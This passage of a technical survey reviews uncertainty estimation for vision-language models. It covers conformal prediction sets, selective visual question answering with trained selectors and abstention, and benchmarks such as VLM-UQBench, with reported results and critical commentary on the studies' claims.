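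Coverage should still hold because the procedure treats calibration and new images alike and never matches a calibration image to its own label. However, the class shares f_k come from the calibration labels alone, so the two groups are not perfectly interchangeable. For instance, a class with no calibration images would have a share of zero, and the formula would give it zero probability for every new image. Setting all the shares equal would fix this but lose most of the benefit for LAC, whose average set would shrink only from 5.52 labels to 5.32, compared with 4.40 for the full method. In the experiments, using the calibration labels this way did no visible harm to coverage, which still averaged 90% when only a tenth of the images were used for calibration.

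The next table gives average set sizes with ViT-B/16 over 15 datasets. The datasets are the 11 from the DOR experiments and four variants of ImageNet.

| Score | 90% coverage: CLIP alone | with Conf-OT | 95% coverage: CLIP alone | with Conf-OT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAC | 5.52 | 4.40 | 10.24 | 7.99 |
| APS | 9.87 | 7.64 | 16.92 | 12.58 |
| RAPS | 8.12 | 6.68 | 12.66 | 10.11 |

Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues describe the improvement as up to 20%, but it ranges from 18% to 26% in these results. Accuracy also rose from 63.8% to 66.7%. The gains were smaller for stronger models. With LAC and the much larger MetaCLIP ViT-H/14, the average set at 90% coverage shrank from 1.79 labels to 1.59.

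Conf-OT needs no training and took about 0.2 seconds longer than plain LAC for a whole dataset. It needs a batch of new images to adjust their predictions, but batches of eight were enough to reduce LAC's average set size to 4.42 labels. Coverage of individual classes improved only a little. With LAC, class coverage differed from the 90% target by an average of 10.4 percentage points before Conf-OT and 9.5 points after it, although some of this difference is chance variation in classes with few test images.

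Methods that adapt to unlabelled images can fall short of their target coverage. TransCLIP, which groups images into clusters, reached only 86.1% coverage with LAC and a ResNet-50 encoder, against a target of 90%. Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues suspect the cause is a part of its loss that compares each image with its neighbours and does not optimise the calibration and test images jointly.

### Local thresholds and rephrased labels

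Conf-OT changes the probabilities and then applies one threshold to all images. Localized conformal prediction, which Fuchs and colleagues tested on CLIP in June 2026, keeps the probabilities but gives each image its own threshold. It gives more weight to calibration images that resemble the new image when picking the quantile, and adjusts the error level so that overall coverage still holds.

Using the cosine similarity between image embeddings as the weights often made the sets larger. On the texture photographs of DTD, the average LAC set grew from 15.76 labels to 16.97. Fuchs and colleagues therefore passed the similarity through a steep S-shaped function, which sharpens the contrast between close and distant images. They chose its slope and midpoint by cross-validation on the calibration set. This reduced the DTD average to 14.62.

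Across all nine datasets in the study, the average LAC set with ViT-B/16 shrank by 5%, from 6.13 labels to 5.85. The reduction was largest (15%) for a score that uses only a label's rank, but those sets were still larger than plain LAC's. The average gap between each class's coverage and the 90% target hardly changed, although local thresholds are meant to even out coverage. Conf-OT's reduction of about 20% is therefore more useful, though the two methods have not been compared on the same images.

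Zeng, Prabhu and colleagues (2026) use another source of information, the wording of the labels, in *Empirical Bayes Conformal Prediction for Vision and Language Models*. They had GPT-4.1 rephrase each class description several times and scored each class by how consistently it ranked near the top. On ImageNet at 95% coverage, CLIP's average set shrank from 10.1 labels to 5.7. Averaging over the rephrasings alone reduced it to 6.9, so the consistency score accounts for about a quarter of the gain. In a comparison of eight newer models, the reduction in set size was 33.5% for the least accurate model and 4.0% for the most accurate.

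### Empty sets

Fuchs and colleagues report an average LAC set size of 0.95 labels on Oxford Pets with the larger ViT-L/14 encoder. Set sizes are whole numbers, so at least 5% of the sets must have been empty.

A label set can be empty when a model is more accurate than the coverage target requires. CLIP's first choice was right for 93.5% of these photographs. Returning that choice every time would exceed the 90% target, so the threshold becomes strict enough to reject even the first choice on some images. For example, if the threshold is a probability of 0.60, an image with probabilities of 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10 gets no label.

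An empty set therefore means that the model's confidence was lower than usual, not that the animal belongs to none of the 37 breeds, so a small set is not always a sign of confidence. A user can avoid empty sets by always keeping the most likely label, which can only raise coverage, or by setting a higher coverage level. APS also avoids most empty sets, with an average of 1.33 labels on the same photographs.

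### Full conformal prediction

Split conformal prediction can use a tuned model if it divides the labelled images between tuning and setting the threshold, which leaves fewer images for each. Full conformal prediction uses every labelled image for both. For a new image, it tries each possible label, adds the image with that label to the labelled set, and trains the classifier on the enlarged set. It keeps the label if the new image's score is not unusually high compared with the other scores. When the method tries the true label, training treats the new image exactly like the others, so exchangeability holds.

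On ImageNet, this means training 1,000 classifiers for every new photograph. Silva-Rodríguez and Konukoglu (2026), in *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers*, estimate that this training would take about 500 seconds per image with ordinary gradient descent. They keep CLIP's embeddings fixed and use a linear classifier that can be updated for one extra image without retraining, which cuts the time to 0.33 seconds.

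Their targeted method, published in September 2026, first uses zero-shot CLIP to discard implausible labels, such as "toaster" for a photograph of a husky. This stage is an ordinary split conformal predictor with an allowed error of 0.5%. Full conformal prediction then tests the remaining labels with an allowed error of 9.5%. The method misses the true label only if one of the stages rejects it, so the total error is at most 10%. The procedure takes about 30 milliseconds per ImageNet photograph.

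The next table compares the methods at 90% coverage on the 11 standard datasets. All the methods used LAC and the same labelled images, 16 per class on average.

| Method | Use of the labels | Mean set size | Median set size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP, split | Threshold | 4.8 | 4.5 |
| Conf-OT | Threshold and class shares | 3.9 | 3.7 |
| Tuned CLIP, split | Half for tuning, half for threshold | 2.2 | 2.1 |
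| Full | All for both | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| Targeted full | All for both | 2.3 | 1.9 |

Tuning on half of the labels shrank the sets far more than Conf-OT did. Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues had dismissed a separate tuning set as unrealistic where labels are scarce, as with rare diseases, but here tuning needed no extra labels. Conf-OT makes most sense when there are too few labels to set half aside for tuning.

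The main benefit of full conformal prediction over the tuned split method is steadier coverage; it has little advantage in average set size. The targeted version achieved at least 89.5% coverage in 81.8% of runs, compared with 77.1% for the tuned split method. On ImageNet at 95% coverage, however, its sets averaged 5.7 labels, compared with 5.5 for zero-shot CLIP and 4.2 for the tuned split method.

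The fast classifier also weakens the guarantee, because it estimates one of its stabilising terms from the calibration images alone. With only four labelled images per class, coverage averaged 88.2% instead of 90%. Retraining exactly for each label gave 88.3%, so the fast classifier is probably not the cause of the shortfall. This is puzzling, because exact full conformal prediction cannot average below 90% if the images are exchangeable. Silva-Rodríguez and Konukoglu do not resolve the discrepancy.

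### Multiple-choice questions

Generative VLMs can also produce conformal sets if a question comes with a list of answers. Captions have no such list, so conformal risk control limits false claims instead. *The Art of Saying "Maybe"* (Azad, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 generative VLMs on six sets of multiple-choice questions about images. The questions cover school science (ScienceQA), diagrams (AI2D), mathematics (MathVision), medical examinations (WorldMedQA-V) and college-level problems (MMMU and MMMU-Pro).

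Each prompt told the model to reply with only the letter of its answer, and the probabilities of the letters served as class probabilities. Half of each dataset was used to set the threshold for 90% coverage, and the other half to test it. Azad and colleagues used LAC, APS and a "margin" score. Their printed formula for the margin score is the gap between the two highest probabilities. That gap is the same for every candidate answer, so it could not select among them, and their code presumably does something else.

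The table shows six of the models, with averages over the six datasets. The entropy is that of the letter probabilities.

| Model | Accuracy | Set size, LAC | Set size, all three scores | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3 8B | 56.8% | 3.2 | 3.7 | 0.612 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 56.2% | 3.4 | 3.9 | 0.074 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 55.5% | 3.6 | 4.1 | 0.786 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 54.3% | 3.7 | 4.1 | 0.071 |
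| GPT-4o mini | 50.2% | 3.7 | 4.3 | 0.502 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 32.4% | 4.7 | 4.9 | 1.278 |

InternVL3 8B had the smallest sets, followed by Llama 4 Scout. InternVL3's LAC sets averaged 1.0 answers on ScienceQA but 6.8 on MMMU-Pro, which has up to ten options. Larger models in a family usually had smaller sets, which Azad and colleagues interpret as the models' better knowledge of their own limits. But smaller sets mostly go with higher accuracy (correlation about −0.75), so much of this may reflect that larger models answer more questions correctly.

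Gemma 3 27B and Llama 4 Scout were the most certain models, as measured by entropy. Gemma put nearly all its probability on one letter but was wrong 46% of the time. These results suggest that low entropy is a sign of poor calibration, whereas Azad and colleagues treat it as a sign of good calibration. Conformal sets correct for such overconfidence because their threshold depends on how the model did on questions with known answers.

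The comparison between scores is less reliable because APS often exceeded the coverage target. On ScienceQA, InternVL3's APS sets had 2.8 answers and 98.8% coverage, while its LAC sets had 92.2% coverage. Part of the difference in set size comes from this extra coverage.

Two of the closed models, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano, return token probabilities. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 do not, so Azad and colleagues prompted them to write a likelihood for each option. They checked this method on GPT-4o mini, where the written likelihoods correlated only weakly with the token probabilities (0.29 on average and 0.04 on MMMU-Pro). The coverage guarantee holds for any score, but weak agreement can make the sets larger than necessary.

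The results for these written likelihoods contain an apparent reporting error. GPT-4o mini's accuracy, coverage and set sizes are the same on all six datasets, and so are Claude Haiku 4.5's, which is not plausible. Only Gemini's figures vary between datasets. Its average LAC set had 2.8 answers on AI2D and 9.1 on MMMU-Pro, which is nearly every option. The benchmark therefore cannot be used to rank these three models by their written likelihoods.

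Azad and colleagues also set the APS threshold on one dataset and tested it on another, which breaks exchangeability. Average coverage barely changed, falling from 93.5% to 92.8%, but a threshold set on MMMU-Pro gave only 83% coverage on both MMMU and the medical questions.

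## Selective visual question answering: declining to answer when an error is likely

A conformal set expresses uncertainty by listing several answers, but a set containing both "yes" and "no" is little help to a blind person who asks a phone whether the pedestrian light shows "walk". Selective prediction instead gives one answer, or none if the model's confidence is below a threshold.

Selective answering is judged by the share answered (the proportion of questions the model answers) and the risk (the error rate among those answers). Suppose a model answers ten questions, ranked here from most to least confident, and gets the fifth and ninth wrong.

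| Answers given | Share answered | Errors | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 4 | 40% | 0 | 0% |
| Top 5 | 50% | 1 | 20% |
| Top 8 | 80% | 1 | 12.5% |
| All 10 | 100% | 2 | 20% |

C@1% is the largest share of questions a model can answer with a risk of at most 1%, which is 40% in this example. It depends heavily on the most confident errors. If the top-ranked answer were wrong, it would take 99 right answers to bring the risk down to 1%, so with ten questions C@1% would be zero. Researchers usually choose the best threshold using the correct answers to the test questions. C@1% therefore measures the best coverage the ranking allows, and a user who has to fix the threshold in advance may do worse.

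### A separate selector

*Reliable Visual Question Answering* (Whitehead, Petryk and colleagues, 2022) tested four models on VQA v2, a collection of questions about everyday photographs in which each question has answers from ten people. A model's answer gets full credit if at least four of those people gave it, and partial credit if one to three did. Risk is the average credit lost on the questions the model answers.

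The most accurate model, CLIP-ViL, scored 70.01%, but it could answer only 6.83% of questions at 1% risk when it used its softmax probability as the confidence. Whitehead and colleagues therefore trained a selector, a small separate network that predicts how much credit an answer will get. Its inputs are CLIP-ViL's internal representations of the image, the question and the two combined, along with the answer probabilities. They also tried vector scaling, which adjusts each possible answer's logit separately.

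| Confidence score | C@1% | C@5% | C@10% | C@20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax probability | 6.83% | 34.08% | 54.00% | 82.30% |
| Vector scaling | 12.43% | 36.02% | 54.03% | 82.54% |
| Selector | 15.66% | 37.92% | 55.81% | 82.74% |
| Perfect ranking | 65.71% | 71.86% | 77.79% | 87.51% |

The selector more than doubled coverage at 1% risk (C@1%) but barely changed it at 20% risk. Even a perfect ranking keeps coverage below 70% at 1% risk, because answers with partial credit count as partly wrong.

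In a smaller comparison on validation data, a selector given only the question had a C@1% of 0.02%, and one given only the image had 0.00%. A selector given all the inputs reached 12.92%. Training it to predict only "right" or "wrong" cut this to 6.51%, probably because it then can't learn that a partly accepted answer is riskier than one every annotator gave.

Whitehead and colleagues left out temperature scaling because they said it does not change the ranking of answers. This is true with two possible answers but not always with more. Suppose the top answer to one question leads a single rival by a logit gap of 1, and the top answer to another leads three rivals by 2 each. Their confidences are 73% and 71%. At a temperature of 0.5 they become 88% and 95%, which reverses their order. Wieczorek, Daun and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Visual Question Answering for Uncertainty-Aware Selective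 Prediction*, found small but consistent gains from temperature scaling.

### Putting a price on errors

Some users will find it easier to say how bad an error is than to choose a risk level. For them, Whitehead and colleagues defined effective reliability, which is the model's average score over all questions. On each question, the model receives the answer's credit if the answer is at least partly right, −c if it is entirely wrong, and 0 if the model declines to answer, where c is the penalty the user sets.

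In the ten-question example with c = 1, answering everything scores (8 − 2)/10, or 60%, and answering only the top four scores 40%. With c = 10, answering everything scores −120% and the top four still score 40%. If answers are simply right or wrong, answering pays when the probability p of being right satisfies

p − c(1 − p) > 0, or p > c/(1 + c)

The confidence threshold for answering is 50% for c = 1, 91% for c = 10 and 99% for c = 100. These thresholds are unreliable when a model's probabilities are poorly calibrated, so Whitehead and colleagues instead chose the threshold that scored best on validation data.

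At c = 100, CLIP-ViL scored −2,163% when it answered every question, 2.82% with the softmax threshold and 8.00% with the selector. A perfect selector would have scored 70.01%, which equals the model's accuracy.

### Learning from Your Peers

A selector learns from examples of right and wrong answers. Whitehead and colleagues took these examples from questions that CLIP-ViL had not seen in training, which meant holding back data that could have improved the model. Training the selector and the model on the same questions works badly if the model has partly memorised them. CLIP-ViL scores 87.40% on its training questions and only about 70% on new ones, so a selector trained on the training questions has too few errors to learn from and accepts too many wrong answers to new questions.

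To train the selector on answers to questions the model had not seen, Dancette, Whitehead and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Selective Visual Question Answering by Learning from Your Peers*, split the training data into ten parts. They trained ten copies of the model, each on nine parts, and had each copy answer the questions in the remaining part. The scores for those answers became the selector's training targets. The final model still trained on all the data, and the ten copies do not run when a user asks a question.

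| C@1% on VQA v2 | CLIP-ViL | OFA-Base | OFA-Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selector trained on held-back data | 15.79% | 23.78% | 30.86% |
| Selector trained on the model's own data | 6.45% | 26.64% | 31.47% |
| Learning from Your Peers | 18.40% | 27.71% | 32.92% |

Dancette and colleagues describe their result as doubling the previous best, from 15.79% to 32.92%. Most of that gain comes from replacing CLIP-ViL with OFA-Large, a stronger model. With the same model, the method adds between two and four points over training the selector on held-back data. It helps most with CLIP-ViL, where the selector trained on the model's own data did worst. The method can also work with much less extra training than ten copies require, since two copies gave OFA-Base nearly the same result (27.64%).

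Wieczorek and colleagues avoid a separate selector by learning a mean and a variance for every weight of the answering model. They run the model with 64 random draws of the weights and use

confidence = average probability − standard deviation

Wieczorek and colleagues score each answer by subtracting the standard deviation of its confidence from the average. Two answers that both average 90%, with standard deviations of 2 and 15 points, would score 88% and 75%. They report the largest gains at risks of 1% or less. Subtracting the standard deviation makes the model underconfident, so they use the plain average where calibration matters.

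### Recent models and harder questions

The VQA v2 results are now mainly of historical interest. *SIEVES* (Rodriguez and Rohrbach, 2026) gives more recent figures for OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, although both companies have since released stronger models. Companies often don't reveal their models' internal representations or token probabilities, so the SIEVES selector uses only the model's outputs.

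The answering model has to zoom in by cropping the image, and the selector receives the crops along with the reasoning and the answer. It predicts whether the answer is correct, whether the crops contain the relevant part of the image, and whether the answer fits the crops. The confidence is the sum of these three predictions, weighted 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Rodriguez and Rohrbach trained the selector on answers from Pixel-Reasoner, a weaker open model, and applied it unchanged to o3 and Gemini.

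The table compares SIEVES with a selector of the same size that predicts only correctness. HR-Bench-8k contains questions about small details in very large images, and VizWiz contains photographs and questions from blind people.

| Model and test | Accuracy | Allowed risk | Share answered, correctness only | Share answered, SIEVES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, HR-Bench-8k | 82.0% | 1% | 1.0% | 8.0% |
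| Gemini 3 Pro, HR-Bench-8k | 90.1% | 1% | 4.5% | 14.4% |
| o3, VizWiz | 46.9% | 20% | 0.0% | 11.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, VizWiz | 43.6% | 20% | 0.0% | 8.1% |

Gemini answered nine out of ten questions correctly on HR-Bench-8k, but at 1% risk it could answer only one in seven. These numbers are not directly comparable with those for VQA v2, where the selectors were trained on the same kind of question as the test. They are also noisy, since Gemini's result on HR-Bench-8k comes from a single run, and results can vary widely between runs. On another test with 191 questions, o3's coverage at 1% risk (C@1%) with SIEVES averaged 12.9%, with a standard deviation of 8.7 points between runs.

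A threshold fixed in advance can also be too strict for a test on which the model does well. Rodriguez and Rohrbach chose thresholds on separate questions, scoring a right answer +1 and an error −2, and used them unchanged on five tests. SIEVES raised o3's average effective reliability from 6.56% to 12.22%. But the threshold was far too strict for HR-Bench-8k, where SIEVES scored 17.93% and o3 would have scored 82.0 − 2 × 18.0 = 46.0% by answering every question. Abstaining did help on VizWiz, where SIEVES scored 6.25% and answering every question would have scored roughly −59%.

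### Looking for more evidence before declining

A low confidence doesn't always mean that the model lacks the information. Srinivasan, Hessel and colleagues (2024), in *Selective "Selective Prediction"*, give an example in which BLIP2, a generative VLM, has low confidence that a floor has tiles in two colours but is confident that the tiles are red and white. Their method, ReCoVERR, looks for such facts when the first answer falls below the threshold:

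1. It turns the question and answer into a statement, such as "the floor has two tile colours", and collects descriptions of the image from an object detector and a captioning model.
2. A language model writes ten related questions, and the VLM answers them.
3. ReCoVERR keeps an answer if the VLM's confidence in it is at least one minus the allowed risk, and if assuming the opposite would change the statement's probability by at least 0.2.
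4. If the collected facts support the statement with a probability of at least 0.9, ReCoVERR gives the original answer. Otherwise it asks more questions, and it declines after ten rounds.

The table shows the share of questions answered in A-OKVQA, a dataset whose questions require outside knowledge, with an allowed risk of 20%. The actual risk is in brackets. The middle column uses only the descriptions from step 1.

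| Model | Threshold only | With descriptions | ReCoVERR |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP2, calibrated | 21.9% (11.9%) | 33.6% (15.1%) | 36.7% (16.1%) |
| InstructBLIP, calibrated | 56.6% (17.5%) | 59.7% (17.8%) | 65.0% (18.6%) |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 59.3% (16.5%) | 61.8% (17.3%) | 72.7% (19.5%) |

For BLIP2, most of the gain comes from the descriptions, and the follow-up questions add only three points. The questions add much more for LLaVA-1.5. However, the plain thresholds were stricter than necessary, so lowering them could also have raised the share of questions answered. Judging from the figures, about 22% of BLIP2's extra answers and 33% of LLaVA-1.5's were wrong. The overall error rate stayed under 20% only because the error rate among the original answers was low enough to offset the extra errors.

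With an allowed risk of 10%, ReCoVERR raised the share of questions BLIP2 answered from 3.4% to 23.6%, but the actual risk was 14.0%. ReCoVERR also depends on the VLM's confidence in the follow-up answers. When Srinivasan and colleagues accepted any follow-up answer with at least 50% confidence, BLIP2's risk rose to 28.4% in the experiment with an allowed risk of 20%.

### Predicting CLIP's errors with ViLU

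A selector can also check CLIP's labels. *ViLU* (Lafon, Karmim and colleagues, 2025) trains a small network on CLIP's embeddings to predict whether the label CLIP chose is wrong. The network needs information about the candidate labels as well as the image, because a photograph of a husky is easy to label if the alternatives are "cat" and "car" but hard if they include "Eskimo dog".

ViLU therefore uses the image embedding v, the text embedding of the predicted label, and a summary of all K candidate labels. The summary comes from cross-attention, which gives each label's text embedding t_j a weight that depends on the image:

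a_j = softmax over j of [(W_Q v) · (W_K t_j) / √d]

summary = Σ_j a_j W_V t_j

Training learns the matrices W_Q, W_K and W_V, and d is the length of the embeddings. The summary has the same size for any number of labels, so the same network can handle a different list. A further network turns the three vectors into a score u between 0 and 1, where 1 means a likely error. The loss for a batch of B images is

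L = −(1/B) Σ_i [w y_i log u_i + (1 − y_i) log(1 − u_i)]

w = log(1 + number right / number wrong)

where y is 1 if CLIP was wrong. With 90 right and 10 wrong predictions, w is log 10, or 2.3, so each error counts more than twice as much as a right prediction.

The weight improves ranking slightly, but it stops the score from matching the probability of error. If w is 2.3 and the prediction for an image has a 10% chance of being wrong, the loss is lowest at u = 20%. The score is mostly near 0 for right predictions and near 1 for wrong ones. Lafon and colleagues call it well calibrated for this reason, but this only shows that the score separates right predictions from wrong ones.

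The table shows the AUROC for telling right predictions from wrong ones. On CC12M, a collection of web images with captions, CLIP had to find each image's caption among 1,024.

| Inputs | ImageNet | CC12M |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP's highest probability, no training | 80.8% | 88.8% |
| Image | 78.7% | 74.0% |
| Image and predicted label | 88.8% | 88.9% |
| Image and summary of all labels | 86.1% | 93.6% |
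| All three | 89.5% | 95.2% |

The summary adds less than a point to the other two inputs on ImageNet, where the set of labels is fixed, but it matters much more on CC12M, where the candidates change with every batch. BayesVLM, which uses no examples of CLIP's errors, reached 81.5% on ImageNet, only slightly above the plain probability. Temperature scaling raised the plain probability's AUROC on Caltech101 from 88.1% to 90.4%, which confirms that it can reorder predictions.

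ViLU beat the plain probability when trained on just 2.5% of the ImageNet data. But a user with a new task still has to label some images, whereas the plain probability is available immediately. Lafon and colleagues also do not report C@1%, which a few very confident errors can greatly reduce while barely changing the AUROC.

### When the data change after training

Selectors can lose much of their advantage on new data. Lafon and colleagues trained ViLU on CC12M and applied it to 12 classification datasets without further training. ViLU's false positive rate averaged 68.6% at the threshold that gives a 95% true positive rate, against 70.5% for the plain probability. ViLU was worse on four datasets, including cars (84.1% against 73.4%), although Lafon and colleagues write that it did better on all 12.

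Dancette and colleagues replaced 10% of the VQA v2 test questions with questions that people had written to fool VQA models. OFA-Large's coverage at 1% risk (C@1%) fell from 16.31% to 1.30% with softmax probabilities, but only from 32.92% to 25.38% with a selector trained using Learning from Your Peers. Adding other unusual questions to the selector's training data did not help.

Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Distribution-Aware Uncertainty Tracking in Vision-Language Representation Learning*, let the error predictor adapt to unlabelled test images. Their method, DDA-UQ, represents each class as a bell-shaped cloud of image embeddings, with the same spread for every class. For each image x it computes

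unusualness = −log P(x)

ambiguity = −Σ_c P(c | x) log P(c | x)

An image whose embedding is far from every class cluster is unusual, and one between two clusters is ambiguous. A small network combines measures of both with the image embedding to predict errors. As new images arrive, DDA-UQ moves the clusters towards them, using its own class probabilities to set how much each image affects each class, but the error-predicting network stays fixed.

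Zhou and colleagues trained the methods on ImageNet and tested them on ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, cartoons and other renditions. DOTA is an existing way to adapt CLIP to test images.

| Method | AUROC, ImageNet | AUROC, ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP's highest probability | 80.8% | 78.3% |
| ViLU | 89.5% | 78.2% |
| ViLU with DOTA | 91.8% | 84.1% |
| DDA-UQ | 92.4% | 90.5% |

On the renditions, ViLU lost all of its advantage over the plain probability, even though CLIP was more accurate on them than on ordinary ImageNet photographs (74.3% against 66.7%). DOTA closed about half the gap between ViLU and DDA-UQ, so a good part of DDA-UQ's lead comes from access to the test images. DDA-UQ updates its clouds from its own predictions, so if it consistently mistakes one class for another, the second class's cloud could shift towards images of the first and make those errors look normal.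 A test on a long stream of images with one such confusion would show how serious this is.

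## VLM-UQBench: testing uncertainty by resampling answers and altering inputs

The trained selectors in the previous section need labelled examples of a model's errors. Agreement among repeated answers needs no labels, but comparing the exact words would count "a sofa" and "it's a couch" as a disagreement. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced for language models in 2023, compares meanings instead:

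1. Sample several answers, usually ten, with some randomness in the choice of tokens.
2. Use a second language model to judge whether one answer implies another, and put two answers in the same group if each implies the other.
3. Calculate the entropy of the groups:

SE = −Σ_k p(C_k) log p(C_k)

Here p(C_k) is the share of answers in group k, or an estimate from the model's token probabilities when those are available. If six of ten answers mean "sofa", three "bed" and one "bench", the entropy is 0.90 nats. If all ten have different meanings, it is 2.30 nats. If all ten have the same meaning, it is zero, whether the answer is right or wrong.

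Such repeated errors can be common. In *Calibrating Uncertainty Quantification of Multi-Modal LLMs using Grounding*, Padhi, Kaur and colleagues (2025) checked 75 answers about medical scans by hand and found that the model LLaVA-Med was consistently wrong on 25 of them.

VL-Uncertainty, a method from 2024, tries to reduce false agreement among answers by altering the input. Before each new answer, it blurs the image a little more and has a language model rephrase the question. It then groups the answers and computes the entropy as before. A model that has recognised a sofa should still answer "sofa" when the photograph is slightly blurred.

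### Separating the sources of uncertainty

If a phone app could detect a problem with a blind user's photograph or question, it could ask the user to retake the photograph or reword the question. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built *VLM-UQBench*, a benchmark that tests whether uncertainty scores respond to both kinds of problem. They have added newer models since publishing it in February 2026.

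The benchmark starts from VizWiz, where five people had marked the reasons why answers to each question might differ. Wang and colleagues used these votes to form four groups:

- Clean: at most one vote for poor image quality, and no more than two for any problem with the question.
- Image: at least four votes for poor image quality, with a clear question.
- Text: a usable image, but at least three people called the question invalid or subjective.
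- Cross-modal: all five people called the question ambiguous, or all five said that the image did not contain the answer.

Three experts removed unclear cases, leaving 150 question-image pairs in each of the first three groups and 122 in the last. All but nine of the cross-modal pairs involve ambiguous questions, so this group is of little use for studying missing evidence.

Wang and colleagues tested nine general uncertainty scores and five designed for VLMs on nine models, though not every score on every model. In the next table, AUROC is the chance that a pair from an uncertain group gets a higher score than a clean pair, whether or not the model's answers are right. "Length" ranks the pairs by the number of words in the answer.

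| Model | Image: semantic entropy | Image: length | Text: semantic entropy | Text: length | Cross-modal: semantic entropy | Cross-modal: length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-8B | 82% | 50% | 85% | 65% | 77% | 70% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 77% | 87% | 84% | 86% | 81% | 75% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 81% | 76% | 83% | 71% | 75% | 72% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67% | 78% | 79% | 70% | 66% | 66% |

Cross-modal uncertainty was the hardest for semantic entropy to detect on eight of the nine models. On Gemma 4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, counting the words in an answer detected poor photographs better than semantic entropy did. These two models refused to answer for 71% and 46% of the poor photographs but only 3% and 2% of the clean ones, and refusals differ in length from ordinary answers. When Wang and colleagues controlled for length, the best sampling-based score fell to 67% on Gemma 4 and 51% on Gemini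 3.1 Pro. InternVL3.5, which refused only 8% of the time, stayed at 85%.

A refusal is a sign of doubt, so length does carry some information about uncertainty. But an app can detect a refusal directly, without generating ten more answers. The effect also depends on the prompt. When the prompt asked for a short phrase, Gemma 4 refused less often, and its best uncertainty score (88%) overtook length (82%).

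All these scores use only the first 20 tokens of each answer. That limit cut short between 84% and 97% of the answers from five of the open models, so for those models the benchmark mostly measures how answers begin.

### Adding uncertainty and watching for errors

The second part of the benchmark alters clean image-question pairs, so each altered pair can be compared with its original. The seven image edits include blur, random noise and pixelation. The five question edits include typos, shuffled words and rewrites that turn a factual question into a matter of opinion. The three cross-modal edits make the question ambiguous, change it to be about something out of view, or darken the part of the image that the question refers to. The clean pairs come from VizWiz, VQA v2 and CLEVR, a set of computer-generated scenes of simple shapes whose contents are known exactly.

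Wang and colleagues measured how often an edit raised the uncertainty score, counting ties as no rise. Because scores also change when the model answers the same input again, they split the samples for one input into two halves and used how often the score rose from one half to the other, 45% to 48%, as the baseline. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, three sampling-based scores rose on average in 80% of cases after random noise, 80% after subjective rewrites, 58% after shuffled words and 55% after ambiguous rewrites.

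Across the four main models, the rate was clearly above the baseline in 117 of 168 settings with image edits, 61 of 120 with question edits and 16 of 40 with cross-modal edits. The cross-modal figure may be low more because of the edits than because of the scores, since GPT-4o wrote the ambiguous questions and nobody checked that they were ambiguous. When Wang and colleagues instead changed CLEVR questions so that several objects definitely fitted the description, scores on two models rose more often than after an edit that preserved the answer, by 28 percentage points.

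A higher uncertainty score is most useful if it signals an error. Many edits caused errors. For example, scattering black and white pixels over the image made Qwen2.5-VL change a right answer to a wrong one on 40.9% of CLEVR questions about an object's properties. But the rise in uncertainty was significantly correlated with such errors in only 693 of 1,902 combinations of model, score, edit and question type, and in 115 the correlation was significantly negative. Nearly a third of the combinations had fewer than ten new errors, so many of the inconclusive results may be due to having so few errors.

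For questions the model first answered correctly, the rise in the score from the original to the altered input separated new errors from answers that stayed correct with a median AUROC of 60%. The score on the altered input alone did better, at 69%. This figure is closer to what a user would experience, because an app receives only the user's photograph and has no clean version to compare it with. The results for Gemini 3.8 Flash are doubtful because about 80% of its new errors involved answers cut off by an output limit. Without them, its median AUROC for the rise fell from 66% to 50%.

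### How answer length changes the best method

*Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal LLMs* (Seifi, Dorovatas and colleagues, September 2026) compares similar scores on 12 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters and tests directly whether the scores predict wrong answers. The table gives average AUROC by answer length. Kernel language entropy resembles semantic entropy but uses degrees of similarity in meaning instead of fixed groups. In self-evaluation, the model judges whether its own answer is true.

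| Score | Runs per question | Short answers | One sentence | Long answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest token entropy, temperature 0.1 | 1 | 62% | 60% | 56% |
| Highest token entropy, temperature 1 | 2 | 75% | 64% | 57% |
| Self-evaluation | 2 | 69% | 72% | 72% |
| Semantic entropy | 11 | 73% | 64% | 72% |
| VL-Uncertainty | 11 | 72% | 61% | 73% |
| Kernel language entropy | 11 | 76% | 68% | 74% |

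For short answers, one extra run at a higher temperature estimated uncertainty nearly as well as ten extra answers. The models generated their actual answers at a temperature of 0.1, which puts nearly all the probability on one token and hides most of their uncertainty. The extra run has to generate a new answer because a different token at any step changes all the later probabilities.

Short answers vary less across samples, so sampling reveals less about uncertainty. On the multiple-choice questions of ScienceQA, ten samples fell into an average of 1.4 groups, compared with more than five for free-form answers. Token entropy is weaker on long answers, because no single token is a good indicator of whether the whole answer is correct. Of the leading scores, only self-evaluation improved clearly with model size. Its average AUROC rose from 66% for the smallest models to 75% for the largest,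 while kernel language entropy stayed between 73% and 75%.

Seifi and colleagues combined these results in a simple rule. It uses token entropy for answers of up to five words and self-evaluation for longer ones, and flags any question to which the model replies "UNKNOWN" when offered that option. The rule reached an average AUROC of 79% with three runs per question, against 74% for kernel language entropy with 11 runs. It still fell well short in selective answering. With an allowed risk of 20%, the model could answer 49% of the questions with short answers, compared with 78% under a perfect ranking.

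VL-Uncertainty did no better than plain resampling in either study. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, it had a lower AUROC than semantic entropy with the same sampler in 10 of 12 comparisons on the four main models. In the later study, the two methods tied at 71% overall. In both studies, answer length strongly affected the results, and no score was best everywhere.

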